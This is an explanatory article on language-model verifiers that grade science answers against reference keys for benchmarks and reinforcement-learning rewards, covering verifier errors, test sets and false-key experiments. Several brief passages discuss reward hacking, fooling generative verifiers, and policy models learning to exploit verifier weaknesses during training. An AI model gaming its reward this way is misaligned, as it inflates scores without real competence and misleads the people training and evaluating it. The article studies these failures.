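# Language-model verifiers that grade open-ended science answers against a reference

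## How a language model checks a science answer against a reference

A reference-matching verifier is a language model that decides whether an answer to a question is correct by comparing it with a stored answer, called the reference answer or answer key. Developers use these verifiers to score models on tests and to supply the reward when they train models by reinforcement learning. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a system that uses one verifier for both. The use in training matters more, because the model learns to produce more of whatever the verifier accepts.

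Language-model verifiers are most needed in science, because many questions in chemistry, biology and medicine call for written explanations. A short program can check that an answer of 17 matches a reference of 17, but it cannot easily check that a student's two-sentence explanation of why a buffer resists changes in pH means the same thing as a chemist's.

### The training loop

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, reports that the name came from a training recipe called Tülu 3 and that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek popularized the method with its R1 model.

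One pass goes like this. The training set pairs each question q with a reference answer a∗. The policy model, which is the model in training, samples several responses to q, each made of some reasoning and a final answer a. The verifier V compares the final answer with the reference and returns a reward r = V(q, a, a∗), usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An update then makes the high-scoring responses more probable. In the most common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the size of the push depends on how a response did relative to the others for the same question:

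Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy model samples eight responses and the verifier accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. The same advantage applies to every token in a response, including its reasoning. Training therefore discourages a correct answer that the verifier rejected as strongly as a wrong one, and it reinforces any faulty reasoning behind an accepted answer. If all eight responses get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the rewards provide no training signal. No step of the loop checks whether the reference answer a∗ is correct.

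### Where rules run out

The simplest verifier is rule-based, meaning a program that compares answers using hand-written rules such as string matching or symbolic algebra. It works well when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, because a programmer can list the few ways to write either.

Formulas and units are harder for rules to match. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π against 90° in a geometry problem and "3 hours" against "180 minutes". *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives cases from its own science data. One question asks for the work done in pushing a box across a rough floor. The reference is 4.9 J, and the rules marked the model's answer of 4.9 N·m wrong. For a question about two partial pressures, the reference is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", and the rules rejected a full sentence that gave the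 same two values, one of them to an extra decimal place. The same substance can also be written as ethanol, ethyl alcohol or C₂H₅OH, and explanations have no standard form.

Additional rules could handle conversions between hours and minutes, but equivalence often depends on the question, which a rule that compares only the two answer strings cannot take into account. A newton-metre is a joule when the question is about work, but it is also the unit of torque, which is not energy. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) makes the same point with 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which may or may not count as the same answer depending on what the question asked for and how strictly the examiner marks.

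In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in a set of real exam questions had the single-term numerical answers that rules can check. Across many subjects, the share was 45.4%. The mathematics reference answers averaged between 34 and 54 words depending on school level, compared with one word in GSM8K, a standard set of arithmetic word problems. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based verifiers seldom accept a wrong answer, so their errors are mostly rejections of correct ones.

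### What goes into the verifier and what comes out

A model-based verifier replaces the rules with a language model and a prompt. Some developers fine-tune a model for the comparison, while others prompt a general-purpose one. Huang and colleagues also describe a hybrid that applies the rules first and uses the language model to recheck only the answers that the rules reject.

The prompt normally contains the question, the reference, the candidate answer and some instructions, which vary. Su and colleagues tell their model to output YES if the candidate and the reference "match exactly" and NO otherwise, and to treat anything unclear, incomplete or ambiguous as wrong. Ma and colleagues tell theirs that it need not redo the question and should only check whether the two answers are equivalent. In the next line, they ask for a Yes if the student's answer is "correct", without distinguishing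 correctness from equivalence.

A third prompt, from *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), is meant for open-ended answers. It has the model identify the key points of the reference, check that the candidate answer contains all of them, and verify that the candidate is factually accurate. When in doubt, the model is to answer No. This is a sensible way to grade an explanation, but if one of the reference's key points is false, no candidate can both contain every key point and be accurate, so even a correct answer should be marked No.

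The next design choice is how much of the response to give the verifier. Su and colleagues give it only the last non-empty line. Ma and colleagues extract a short answer from a box or from a phrase such as "the solution is:", and they assign a reward of −0.5 if they can't extract one, regardless of the response's quality. Neither verifier receives the reasoning, which keeps the task small and leaves less text to sway the verdict. However, this also prevents them from distinguishing a good derivation from a bad one, no matter how capable the underlying model is.

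A verifier can also work without a reference. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), the model receives the question and the whole candidate solution and judges whether the solution is correct. Su and colleagues consider this much harder than checking against a reference, and about as hard as finding the first mistake in the solution. A reference is useful mainly because it lets the model read and compare two answers instead of working out the science itself.

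The system then has to turn the verifier's output into a reward. A discriminative verifier gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and the training code can use that verdict in two ways. It can convert YES to 1 and NO to 0, or it can use the probability the verifier assigned to the word, which Su and colleagues call a soft reward. For example, a YES with probability 0.7 gives a reward of 0.7, and a NO with probability 0.9 gives a reward of 0.1. They introduced soft rewards for subjects where the references vary widely and a 1 or 0 would overstate how clear the match is.

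A generative verifier writes out some reasoning before giving its verdict. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the question is a differential equation, the reference solution curve is 1/y = −x² + Cx, and the student wrote y = 1/(Cx − x²). The verifier copies out both equations, reorders the terms of the reference, inverts it to get the student's equation, and ends with "Final Decision: Yes". A string comparison would have rejected the student's answer, and a model that had to answer in one word would have needed to do the algebra without writing it down.

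(The labels are slippery. Su and colleagues call their verifier generative because a language model generates the verdict as a token. It writes no reasoning, so by the definitions just given it is discriminative.)

*Seed1.5-Thinking* (ByteDance, 2025) describes both a direct verifier and one that reasons first. When the reference was 2¹⁹ and the candidate was 524288, which are the same number, the direct verifier alternated between YES and NO. The reasoning verifier gave consistent verdicts but used considerably more computation. ByteDance also argues that written reasoning makes reward hacking harder, meaning a rise in reward without a matching rise in what the reward was supposed to measure. Huang and colleagues concluded the opposite after finding that generative verifiers were easier to fool.

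### How two teams built theirs

Su et al. and Ma et al. each trained a small model to imitate a large model's verdicts, because calling the large model on every sampled answer would cost too much. Neither team had people label verdicts for training.

Su and colleagues, at Tencent AI Lab and Soochow University, used 773,000 school mathematics questions and 638,000 college-level exam questions in at least 48 subjects. The college questions were originally multiple choice. The team deleted the wrong options and kept the text of the right one as the reference, which is an easy way to get many expert-written answers. The team does not discuss one drawback, which is that an examiner writes the right option to be the best of four, so it may not be the only good answer once the other three are removed.

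To train the verifier, Su and colleagues took 20,000 questions from each collection and ran reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model, sampling four answers per question. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an Alibaba model about ten times larger, judged every answer, and the team fine-tuned a second 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce the resulting 160,000 judgments. Because the answers came from a model in training instead of a fixed one, the verifier saw the kind of uneven and badly formatted output it would later have to grade. It learned what counts as a match from the larger model. Su and colleagues found that the larger model's judgments agreed closely with GPT-4o's, but the two models could share the same mistakes.

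Ma and colleagues, a group centred on the University of Waterloo, put as much work into the questions as into the verifier. They started with WebInstruct, a collection of about 5 million items from sites such as StackExchange and educational portals, went back to the original pages, and dropped every question without a clearly identifiable human-written answer. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to select questions with short, checkable answers, which left about a million. After removing the easier mathematics, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash attempt each question eight times. They discarded questions it got right every time as too easy, and those it got wrong every time as probably garbled. They released the remaining questions, about 230,000, as WebInstruct-Verified.

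The verifier, General-Verifier, is a generative model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on Gemini's attempts and Gemini's judgments of them. It receives the question, the reference and the extracted short answer, and writes a few lines before giving its verdict.

In *General-Reasoner*, an answer the verifier accepts earns a reward of 1, minus 0.05 for each unit by which its length differs from the reference's, up to ten units. This penalty was meant to discourage rambling, but it also means that a correct answer phrased in at least ten units more or fewer than the reference earns 0.5, half the reward of one that is the same length.

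The rule about eight failures removes questions whose reference answer is wrong, as the team intended, but it also removes questions that Gemini always gets wrong even though the reference answer is right. The procedure can't distinguish the two. It can also keep a question whose reference answer is wrong if Gemini gives the same wrong answer. ByteDance's team handled this problem differently by sending a question to human experts when strong models agreed with one another but not with the reference, because they suspected the reference was wrong.

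Other researchers soon used Ma and colleagues' work in their own. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled training data in six domains and graded answers in five of them with rules or program execution. For science, they took questions from WebInstruct-Verified and rewards from the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. They cut 232,000 science questions to 3,600, partly because they considered both the data and the verifier noisier in science than elsewhere. They also removed every question on which a weak model matched the reference answer more often than a strong one. In their experience, this pattern often meant that the reference answer was wrong, and they suspect that the weak model had memorized the faulty question and answer during earlier training.

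### What "correct" can mean

So far, "correct" has covered three different properties of an answer: agreement with the reference, truth, and reasoning that supports the conclusion. A reference-matching verifier tests agreement directly. It tests truth only as far as the reference is true, and it can test the reasoning only if the reasoning is included in its prompt.

A false accept is an incorrect answer that the verifier marks correct, and a false reject is a correct answer that it marks incorrect. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. If 50 of 100 answers are correct and a verifier accepts 40, of which 36 are correct, its precision is 90% and its recall is 72%. Gupta and Joshi point out that the meaning of "correct" is a choice, since someone who wants rewards to track valid reasoning has to count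 an accepted right answer reached by flawed steps as a false accept, while someone who cares only about final answers does not. Huang and colleagues labelled their test data by whether each response aligned with the target answer, so their precision and recall measure agreement with that answer rather than truth.

A key error occurs when the reference answer is wrong, incomplete or tied to an assumption that the question does not state. A verifier will then give bad verdicts even if it compares answers with the reference perfectly.

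In an invented example, the question is how old a piece of charcoal is if it retains 25% of its original carbon-14, which has a half-life of 5,730 years. Carbon-14 falls from 100% to 25% in two half-lives, so the reference answer is 2 × 5,730 = 11,460 years. The verifier compares four candidate answers with this reference.

The first, "1.146 × 10⁴ years", is the reference value in scientific notation, so rejecting it would be a false reject by any standard.

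"Two half-lives" is also correct, but the verifier has to multiply by the half-life given in the question to see that it matches the reference. A verifier that received only the two answers could not do this. A strict examiner who wanted the answer in years might even call it unfinished, the same problem as with 1 + π.

"5,730 years" is false and disagrees with the reference. Accepting it would be a false accept.

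The last candidate reaches 11,460 years by assuming that carbon-14 disappears at a steady 25 percentage points every 3,820 years. Three such steps remove 75 points and give the reference answer. The assumption contradicts the question, because it would leave 62.5% after one half-life instead of the 50% that the definition requires. A verifier that receives only the final line will accept this answer. The answer does match the reference and is correct, but training will then reinforce a false account of radioactive decay.

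Now suppose the reference answer was mistakenly entered as 17,190 years, which is three half-lives and would leave 12.5%. The table adds a fifth candidate who makes the same mistake. It assumes that the verifier compares only final answers and does so perfectly.

| Candidate | True? | Soundly derived? | Verdict if the reference is 11,460 | Verdict if the reference is 17,190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
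| 1.146 × 10⁴ years | Yes | No derivation given | Accept | Reject |
| Two half-lives | Yes | No derivation given | Accept | Reject |
| 5,730 years | No | No derivation given | Reject | Reject |
| 11,460 years, by linear loss | Yes | No | Accept | Reject |
| 17,190 years | No | No derivation given | Reject | Accept |

If "correct" means true, the verifier now falsely rejects the first two candidates, even though it compared them with the reference accurately. It still rejects "5,730 years", as it should. It also rejects the candidate that used a linear theory, which is the result someone grading derivations would want, but the reason has nothing to do with the derivation.

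A real verifier might not behave like the one in the table, because it also has parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training rather than from the prompt. Radiocarbon dating is common textbook material, so the verifier might accept 11,460 years even though that contradicts the key. This would count as a false accept against the reference, although the answer is correct. Relying on parametric knowledge in the same way would produce wrong grades when the key is right and the model's knowledge is wrong.

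An answer key can contain errors other than typing mistakes. If the question had not given the half-life, the reference answer of 11,460 years would depend on an unstated assumption. Radiocarbon laboratories still conventionally calculate raw ages with an older half-life of 5,568 years, so a specialist could defend an answer of 11,136 years.

### Four charges

The charcoal example illustrates four criticisms of these verifiers. The first is that they favor conventional phrasing, accepting "11,460 years" but rejecting "two half-lives". The second is that they favor consensus framings, so when a question allows more than one defensible approach, they accept the usual one and reject the specialist's 11,136. The third is that they accept confident wrong answers, so "5,730 years" might pass if stated confidently enough. The fourth is that they reject correct but unfamiliar derivations. A verifier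 that receives only the last line can do this only when the derivation leaves the answer in an unusual form, such as 5,730 × log₂ 4 years, but one that reads the whole response could also mark down the derivation itself.

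## Accuracy on answers that people have already labelled

The simplest test of a verifier is to have people mark a batch of answers and count how often the verifier gives the same marks. Each item in such a test set has a question, a reference answer, a language model's response and a human label. Four of these sets include science. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers answers in four subjects. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set, SCI-VerifyBench, and a verifier trained to accompany it. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does the same with a broader set, VerifierBench. *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, by a team mostly at Meta, adds Principia VerifyBench, a small set in which every answer is a mathematical expression.

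| Test set | Team | Items | Subjects | Who made the labels | How the team chose the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | Li and colleagues | 3,989 | Mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology | Two annotators and a reviewer per item | University and competition questions |
| SCI-VerifyBench | Zheng and colleagues | 2,500 | The same four plus general questions, 500 each | At least two graduates per item, who had to agree | Answers that divided five language models |
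| VerifierBench | Liu and colleagues | 2,817 | General reasoning 1,151, mathematics 900, knowledge 387, science 379 | Annotators and subject experts | Answers still in dispute after two rounds of voting by models |
| Principia VerifyBench | *Reasoning over mathematical objects* | 168 | Mathematics, physics, engineering | Two annotators per item, who had to agree | Answers that divided a language model and a rule-based checker |

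(Yan and colleagues published a different benchmark in 2025 that is also called VerifyBench. It covers general, logical and mathematical reasoning, and its hard subset of 1,000 items comes up again below. Zheng and colleagues describe both benchmarks but attach each description to the wrong team.)

Three of the four teams looked for answers on which models disagreed. This makes good use of the annotators' time, but a verifier with 75% accuracy on SCI-VerifyBench would probably do better on ordinary answers. All five models that screened SCI-VerifyBench also appear in its results, where the selection counts against them. If every screening model made the same mistake about an answer, such as accepting a convincing wrong one, the team discarded that answer as easy before any person saw it, so the test doesn't include it.

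The sets also contain little open-ended writing. Reference answers in SCI-VerifyBench average 25 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and Liu and colleagues removed proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers with no clear tolerance. These results mostly cover formulas, names, numbers and short phrases, so they are much weaker evidence of how well verifiers grade paragraphs of explanation.

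### Precision and recall by subject

Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote all the responses in VerifyBench. They average about 4,500 tokens, so a verifier that reads the whole response has to find the final answer in pages of working. Li and colleagues tested general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and several trained verifiers. The trained verifiers included General-Verifier, which Ma and colleagues built for *General-Reasoner*, and xVerify, a family of small discriminative verifiers trained on GPT-4o's judgments.

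The paper gives accuracy and recall for each subject but not precision, which can be calculated from the counts implied by the published percentages. Nearly all the biology accuracies correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 249, and the biology recalls to whole numbers out of 112. The biology results must therefore rest on about 249 answers, 112 of them correct, although the paper describes about 1,000 questions per subject. The same arithmetic gives 362 correct answers out of 999 in mathematics, 343 out of 995 in chemistry and 876 out of 997 in physics.

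The table shows three verifiers that read the full response and could write up to 4,000 tokens. The recall figures are the published ones, and the precision figures are calculated from these counts.

| Subject | Share of answers that are correct | xVerify-8B: precision / recall | Qwen3-14B: precision / recall | General-Verifier: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 89% / 56% | 80% / 80% | 54% / 88% |
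| Physics | 88% | 99% / 93% | 98% / 99% | 96% / 98% |
| Chemistry | 34% | 93% / 97% | 85% / 96% | 59% / 89% |
| Biology | 45% | 86% / 91% | 77% / 93% | 65% / 86% |

In mathematics, xVerify-8B rejected 44% of the correct answers but seldom accepted a wrong one. General-Verifier erred the other way, and nearly half of the mathematics answers it accepted were wrong. That is worrying because other teams have used it to supply rewards, but the test was not quite fair. Ma and colleagues designed General-Verifier to read a short extracted answer, and here it was given the whole response with a prompt written for xVerify.

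The physics figures are inflated because 88% of the physics answers were correct, so a verifier that accepted every answer would have a precision of 88% and a recall of 100%.

Zheng and colleagues report only accuracy for SCI-VerifyBench. They balanced correct and incorrect answers, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-5, the strongest general model they tested, scored 83% in mathematics, 75% in physics, 88% in chemistry and 89% in biology. xVerify-8B scored 56% in physics, barely better than guessing. The team's own 8-billion-parameter model, SCI-Verifier, averaged 86.3% over the whole set, compared with 84.9% for GPT-5, but scored seven points lower than GPT-5 in chemistry.

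SCI-Verifier had an advantage on that test because its training data came from the same process. It also did about as well as GPT-5 on test sets that other teams built. It scored 93.0% on VerifierBench, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5, and 90.3% on the hard subset from Yan and colleagues, compared with 90.4% for GPT-5.

Principia VerifyBench is the only one of the four with published precision and recall. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had a precision of 97% and a recall of 92%, and OpenAI's o3 had 93% for both. General-Verifier again wrongly accepted more answers than it wrongly rejected, with a precision of 83% and a recall of 93%. The largest CompassVerifier model did the opposite, with a precision of 94% and a recall of 87%.

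The rule-based checker in that test, math-verify, agreed with the human labels only 6% of the time, while o3 agreed 94% of the time. The two figures add up to 100% because the team only included answers on which the two disagreed. The result therefore shows that o3 is usually right when they differ, but not how often either one is wrong overall. The team also took equal numbers of answers from each direction of disagreement, which is why math-verify appears to accept so many wrong answers (88 of the 93 in the set). Huang and colleagues found that in ordinary use, rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers.

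### Which equivalent answers verifiers miss

Verifiers have the most trouble with formulas. Liu and colleagues asked each verifier for an immediate verdict and reported accuracy and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for seven types of answer. GPT-4o had an F1 of 82% on multiple-choice answers and 11% on formulas. Its F1 and accuracy on formulas together imply that it accepted only about 7 correct ones. CompassVerifier-32B accepted about 86 correct formulas from the same 343 answers, so GPT-4o must have wrongly rejected at least 79.

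The papers give examples of what a verifier has to recognize in each subject:

- In mathematics, a question in VerifierBench has the reference 2√2 and a response of √8. These are the same number, and the annotators marked the response correct.
- In physics, a question in VerifyBench asks for the path of a particle with constant acceleration. The reference is y = ⅔x − 20/3 and the response is x = (3/2)y + 10. Both describe the same line, but the verifier has to rearrange one to see it. A question in SCI-VerifyBench only needs a change of units, from 7.16 mm to 7,160 μm.
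- In chemistry, a question in SCI-VerifyBench gives the systematic name of a molecule and asks for its SMILES string, which is a way of writing a structure as a line of text. One of the alternative answers is the systematic name itself.
- In biology, a question asks which bases pair up when a strand of RNA folds. The reference is a row of dots and brackets, and an alternative answer lists the pairs by position: 2 with 30, 3 with 29, and so on.

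The last two examples are debatable. The chemistry answer identifies the right molecule but only repeats the name given in the question, so a chemistry teacher would probably give it no marks. The biology answer gives the right structure as a list of pairs, but the question required dots and brackets. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to count two answers as equivalent if one could be transformed into the other.

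Language models wrote these alternative answers, which make up 30% of SCI-VerifyBench. Some of the instructions they were given were loose, with worked examples that list "ice bath" as an alternative to a reaction temperature of 80 °C and the sodium salt of acetic acid as an alternative to the acid itself. One alternative for the chemistry question above is a SMILES string for a different molecule, with three nitrogen atoms instead of four. Five models screened out clearly wrong rewrites and people labelled the rest, so errors like these may not have made the labels wrong.

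They do make it harder to interpret GPT-5's accuracy on the rewritten answers, which fell below 50% in mathematics and physics. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a weakness in recognizing equivalent answers. That is plausible, since rewriting in these subjects involves factoring, series expansions and changes of variable. But they give a single score, which does not separate good rewrites that GPT-5 rejected from bad ones that it accepted.

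Other cases depend on what the question asked for, as with 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. Liu and colleagues had annotators explain their verdicts and sorted the explanations into more than 30 patterns. If a question asks for a decrease, −5 and 5 can both be right. An unsimplified formula is correct unless the question asked for simplification. When the reference lists several acceptable answers, one is enough unless the question asked for all. A number with extra decimal places is wrong if it does not round to the reference. The team's own four prompts differ on rounding. One allows a 1% tolerance, two require values that match when rounded, and one has no instruction on rounding.

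Training can teach a verifier to recognize some equivalent answers written in different forms. Liu and colleagues had the DeepSeek-V3 model rewrite reference answers by rearranging symbols, rationalizing denominators, or switching between fractions and decimals. They checked the results with a symbolic algebra program and had experts review a sample. Adding 18,118 of these examples to the training data of their 7-billion-parameter verifier raised its accuracy on VerifierBench from 84.0% to 86.7% and its F1 from 79.8% to 82.8%. Also adding examples based on the annotators' error patterns raised accuracy to 87.5%.

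Strong models can still contradict themselves. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* used GPT-OSS-120B to sort eight answers into matching groups. The model sometimes judged that the first answer matched the second and the second matched the third, but that the first did not match the third. At least one of those three verdicts must be wrong. The paper gives a procedure for detecting such contradictions and repairing the groups.

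### Whether written reasoning helps

A verifier that can write out its working can rearrange an equation for a particle's path or convert units before grading the answer. Zheng and colleagues compared models with and without written reasoning on two earlier benchmarks and found that reasoning improved accuracy. When they trained the same model both ways on the same data, the version without reasoning did substantially worse.

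More reasoning did not reliably mean better verdicts, though. On SCI-VerifyBench:

| Verifier | Accuracy | Average tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 75.2% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.2% | 110 |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 385 |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 86.3% | 491 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.6% | 4,601 |

Qwen3-235B wrote thousands of tokens for each verdict and did about as well as a much smaller model that wrote a single token. When Zheng and colleagues trained their own verifier, they similarly found that imitating a large model's complete reasoning made the outputs much longer without improving accuracy, so they trained on short summaries instead. Their explanation is that checking equivalence takes a few well-directed steps rather than a long search.

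VerifyBench provides weaker evidence that reasoning improves accuracy. Qwen3-14B, a general model that reasons before it answers, reached 91.1% accuracy, but xVerify-9B reached 91.0% with a one-word verdict. General-Verifier also reasons but scored 79%.

The number of tokens a verifier writes matters most in training, where a run can last a thousand steps. The runs in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* sampled 32 responses to each of 256 questions at every step, which makes 8,192 verdicts. At 491 tokens per verdict, a verifier would write about 4 million tokens per step, compared with 8,192 for one that writes a single token per verdict.

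The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Zheng and colleagues replaced their own prompt with one adapted from xVerify, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B on SCI-VerifyBench rose from 70% to 78%. On the hard subset from Yan and colleagues, the same change lowered one Qwen3 model's accuracy from 89% to 75%. SCI-Verifier's accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in both tests. Scores for models not trained as verifiers therefore depend on the prompt, and small gaps in these tables are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

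### Why short mathematical answers are easier

Google DeepMind found that its language-model grader, AnswerAutoGrader, agreed almost perfectly with human graders on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-style mathematics problems with short answers.

This result differs from the one on VerifyBench, where mathematics had the lowest recall for two of the three verifiers in the table, because the answers are of a different kind. A problem that ends in "find the smallest n" has a single value as its answer, which can be written in few ways, and the grader can usually confirm a match with a line of arithmetic. People who build a benchmark of such problems can also leave out any whose answers would be hard to compare. VerifierBench and Principia VerifyBench were instead built from answers that are hard to compare, and many of their mathematics answers are whole expressions.

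Near-perfect agreement with human labels on short olympiad answers is good evidence that a strong model can find a final answer and compare it with a reference. It is much weaker evidence that the model can grade a reaction mechanism or an explanation of a biological process, because the grader must also decide which parts of the reference are essential and whether an answer with a different emphasis is still correct.

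### Unusual wording or failed equivalence

The first criticism of verifiers was that they favor conventional phrasing. In all four sets, at least one verifier rejected correct answers because they were written differently from the reference. These rejections could come from a bias against unusual wording, or simply from a failure to recognize that two answers mean the same thing.

Most of the evidence fits the second explanation. Verifiers do worst in mathematics and physics, where recognizing a match can require algebra. GPT-5's best subject in SCI-VerifyBench was the general questions, where it scored 90%. A typical rewrite there turns "President Kelly Wade" into a full sentence naming Kelly Wade as president. xVerify-8B accepted 97% of the correct chemistry answers in VerifyBench, where the annotators allowed common names, systematic names and formulas for the same substance. If verifiers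 mainly penalized unfamiliar wording, they should have done worse on both sets of answers.

Verifiers also accept many wrong answers. When people labelled the disputed answers for VerifierBench, most were wrong, and Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that language models tend to accept too many answers. The team removed some of the wrong answers to balance the set.

One result supports the criticism better. On the short-text answers in VerifierBench, which rarely need algebra, the verifier that Su and colleagues trained accepted about 20 correct answers, calculated as for the formulas, while CompassVerifier-32B accepted about 81. However, Su and colleagues' prompt requires an exact match, so their verifier may have been following strict instructions. The answers also came from logic puzzles and trivia, not only science.

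The four teams' results show that verifiers miss equivalent answers, especially formulas, but not whether verifiers are also more likely to accept familiar wording. A proper test would compare how often a verifier accepts the same correct answer written in a standard way and in an unusual way, with no calculation needed to get from one to the other. None of the teams reports that comparison.

The two explanations have much the same effect on a model in training. If the verifier accepts y = ⅔x − 20/3 more often than x = (3/2)y + 10, the model will learn to write the first form.

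### What a fixed set of answers cannot show

The labels in these sets mostly record whether a response agrees with the reference. Li and colleagues asked their annotators to judge alignment with the reference answer, after reviewers had checked the questions and references twice. In their prompts, Zheng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tell the verifier that the reference is always correct and must never be questioned. If the reference is wrong, a verifier can be scored as correct for accepting a false answer.

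Liu and colleagues looked for some of these cases by letting annotators label an item invalid if its question or reference was badly damaged, for example if part of it was missing. But the 199 invalid items also include responses that were cut off or stuck in a loop, and the main results count all of them as incorrect. Annotators would not notice a reference that is complete and well written but wrong, because finding one takes an expert who is willing to question the reference.

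The other limitation is that the models that wrote these responses were not trained to get high scores from the verifiers under test. During such training, a weakness that affects one response in a thousand in a fixed set can become common once the policy model learns to produce responses that exploit it.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes an experiment showing that a verifier's accuracy on labelled answers can poorly predict the results of training with it. The team trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with each of three verifiers and measured its average score on a group of mathematics and science benchmarks. They did this once with DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems with mostly numerical answers, and once with their own questions, whose answers are equations, matrices and other expressions.

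| Verifier that supplied the reward | Agreement with people on Principia VerifyBench | Score after training on mostly numerical answers | Score after training on expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| math-verify | 6% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-Verifier | 83% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier made little difference to training when the answers were mostly numerical, but a large difference when they were expressions. On expressions, training with General-Verifier left the model worse than before, and worse than training with math-verify, even though General-Verifier had agreed with people far more often on Principia VerifyBench. Part of the reason is that this test set was chosen to expose math-verify's failures. The paper suggests that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage in training, but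 its results do not show which of General-Verifier's errors were responsible.

GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage as the verifier in this experiment because it had also written the questions, and the reference answers were the majority vote of its own eight attempts. The verifier and the answer key could therefore share the same mistakes and notation. This advantage is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the benchmark scores came from problems written by other people.

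Liu and colleagues found that two verifiers with very different accuracy on labelled answers gave similar results when used for training. On VerifierBench, CompassVerifier-32B had an average F1 of 88% and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B only 42%. When each supplied the reward for training on mathematics problems, the resulting models scored 21.2% and 19.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. A model trained with math-verify scored 8.9%. Qwen2.5-32B was one of the models used to screen VerifierBench, so the test contained many answers that were hard for it to judge. The answers in training were evidently easier for it.

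## Experiments that change or falsify the reference

The labelled test sets treat the reference as correct, so they can't show how much a verdict depends on the reference and how much on what the model learned in training. Experimenters can separate the two by changing only the reference and keeping the question and answer fixed.

### Physics answers marked with a true key, a false key and no key

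*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,151 physics questions. The team, at Durham University in England, took 350 questions from GCSE papers (exams for 16-year-olds), 370 from A-level papers (for 18-year-olds) and 431 from university textbooks. Most were worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had answered all the questions for a previous study. Three people at Durham marked every answer with the reference in front of them, and the majority mark became the standard.

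Five models then marked the same answers under three conditions. In the blind condition, they saw only the question and the answer. In the second, they also saw the official solution. In the third, they saw a false solution instead, which DeepSeek-V3.2 had made by changing the official one mechanically: shifting the number by a factor of ten, doubling it, flipping its sign, replacing a zero, or switching the multiple-choice letter. The prompt was the same for official and false solutions, so it did not tell the models when a solution was false.

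The error in the table is the gap between the model's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. The committee mark is the average of the five models' marks.

| Marker | Blind | True solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
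| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

For comparison, individual human markers differed from their own majority by 0.051 on average. The true solution cut the committee's error by about a third, and the false one raised it to two and a half times the error without a solution. Every model did worse with a false solution than with none, so the false solution must have changed many verdicts from right to wrong.

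People gave full marks to 652 of the answers. When the models graded those answers against a false solution, they took away between 29% and 60% of the marks, depending on the model, so they still gave a good deal of credit to correct answers that contradicted the solution they were given.

The false solution affected the order of the marks less. The rank correlation between the committee's marks and the human marks (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was 0.85 blind, 0.89 with the true solution and 0.77 with the false one. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models could still tell good answers from bad. This is limited evidence about training, because the study has one answer per question. Its correlation therefore compares answers to different questions, whereas GRPO compares several answers to the same question. If the key to that question is false, all the correct answers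 in the group can score 0, even if the verifier ranks answers to different questions well.

### Why the true key did not rescue correct answers

In the blind condition, the five models unanimously gave full marks to 13 answers that people had given zero, and zero to 9 answers that people had given full marks. With the true solution, unanimous over-crediting fell to 2 cases, but unanimous under-crediting rose to 12.

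Yeadon and colleagues explain this by arguing that the two errors have different causes. A model over-credits a wrong answer because it looks right, with suitable units, scientific notation and a believable size. The true solution supplies a number that exposes the mistake. A model under-credits a correct answer because it fails to recognize it when the phrasing, rounding or approach is unfamiliar. The solution doesn't help with that, and may make it worse by giving the model a stricter template.

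One of the team's examples asks how much longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard football field. The key is 9.4 yards, and all five models gave a score of zero to the answer 9.361 yards, which rounds to 9.4. Another example asks for an estimate of how many books a library can hold, and a reasonable estimate may be far from the key. The team blames an exact-match standard for the rejection of answers like 9.361. This explanation is odd for the blind condition, where the models had no reference answer to match.

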